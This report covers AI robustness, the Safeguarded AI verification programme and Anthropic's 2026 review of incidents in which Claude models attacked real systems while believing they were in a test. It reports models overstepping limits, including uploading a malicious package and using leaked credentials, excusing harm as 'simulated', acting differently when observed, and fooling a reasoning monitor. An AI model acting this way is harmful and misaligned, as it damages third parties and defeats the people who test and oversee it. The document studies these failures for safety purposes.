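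Researchers disagree about whether AI robustness is a new problem. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Kohli said that ordinary software and machine learning have the same underlying problem, which is that people specify only part of what they want. Training examples, for instance, give the right answers only for those examples. Operating systems used to crash often, and decades of work on testing and verification made such failures rare. Kohli expected similar progress in machine learning.

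Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, liked the comparison but thought it did not hold for very capable AI. A mistake with traffic lights can kill people, but engineers can state the requirement precisely, for example that crossing streams of traffic never have a green light at the same time. For a system that can do almost anything, mistakes may be much more harmful and nobody can write an equivalent rule. Shah considered this a difference in kind. Kohli accepted part of the point in the interview, asking in what language anyone would specify the behaviour of an AI that can solve any problem.

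The library proofs support Kohli where the requirement is easy to state. They are not evidence against Shah, because "this program does not crash" is much more like the rule for traffic lights than like "this advice does no harm". Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, goes further than Shah and argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. Part of the argument is that the problem of a system verifying its own meaning is NP-complete even in simplified forms. NP-completeness alone is not decisive, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still settle many useful cases.

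The largest attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice has moved towards requirements that are easy to state. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, launched the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's lead author. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme stopped funding specialised AI for this purpose because general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills anyway.

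In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann reports that ARIA moved £18 million from that work to tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall for power grids and water systems. An earlier American programme is somewhat encouraging because its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

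Progress since 2024 has been fastest on the verifier. Ammann expects that as machines take over the proofs, trust will rest mainly on "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must still understand and audit. The programme still aims to build models of hospitals, supply chains and the climate.

### A simulation that was real

Without a formal specification to verify a system against, developers depend on tests, whose results can be misleading if an agent is wrong about whether it is being tested. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find a secret piece of text on a target machine. According to its instructions, the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

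In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public collection from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, was the first account of this case and two others. The company concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

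The new evidence came mainly from restarting the model at chosen points in the record and changing some of what it saw. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm but carried on much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model that saw single outputs from the incident, without the preceding context, were also much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from real systems. Anthropic describes this as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Attempts to read the model's internal state gave only weak evidence that it did not believe what it wrote, which is not enough to establish deliberate pretence.

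The other models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but, because the company had the same name as the fictional target, assumed that the exercise permitted the attack. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It stopped when it discovered its mistake, but in most reruns from the same point it continued.

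Isolating the tests properly would have prevented these four incidents, but isolation is not always possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's pre-release checks had not predicted any of this. They had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and offered no permitted way to succeed. The company has since built one, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent.

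The lower figure is hard to interpret because the newer models took harmful actions only after describing their surroundings as simulated, which in this test they were. The models might behave much better on real systems, or they might justify harmful actions there by calling those systems simulated, as Mythos 5 did. Anthropic is cautious about applying the result outside the laboratory.

Other findings indicate that a model's behaviour depends on how it interprets its situation. Mythos 5 stopped once it had unmistakable evidence that the internet was real. When researchers questioned it afterwards, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers. These results come from one company's study of a few unusual cases, so they do not show how often models in general change their behaviour when they detect a test.

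The effect can distort a test in either direction. A model that attacks a target because it recognises the target as simulated will look more dangerous than it is in use. The opposite error is worse for safety. Dalrymple and colleagues warned in 2024 that a system might recognise features found only in tests and behave well whenever it sees them. Suppose such a model never misbehaves when it detects a test but does so in 5 per cent of real tasks. After 3,000 clean test runs, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate at no more than 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of the true figure. Further tests that the model can recognise would lower the estimate without changing the true rate.

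Monitoring a model in use avoids the need for a realistic imitation, but the monitor has to assess the situation independently of the model. Anthropic tried several monitors on the records of the incidents. One that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness missed the Mythos 5 attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. Littlewood and Rushby's formula includes a term for such failures, which a controller and its monitor share. Anthropic's filters on its public model Claude Fable 5, which block hacking-related requests, would have stopped all three of the incidents it studied in depth.
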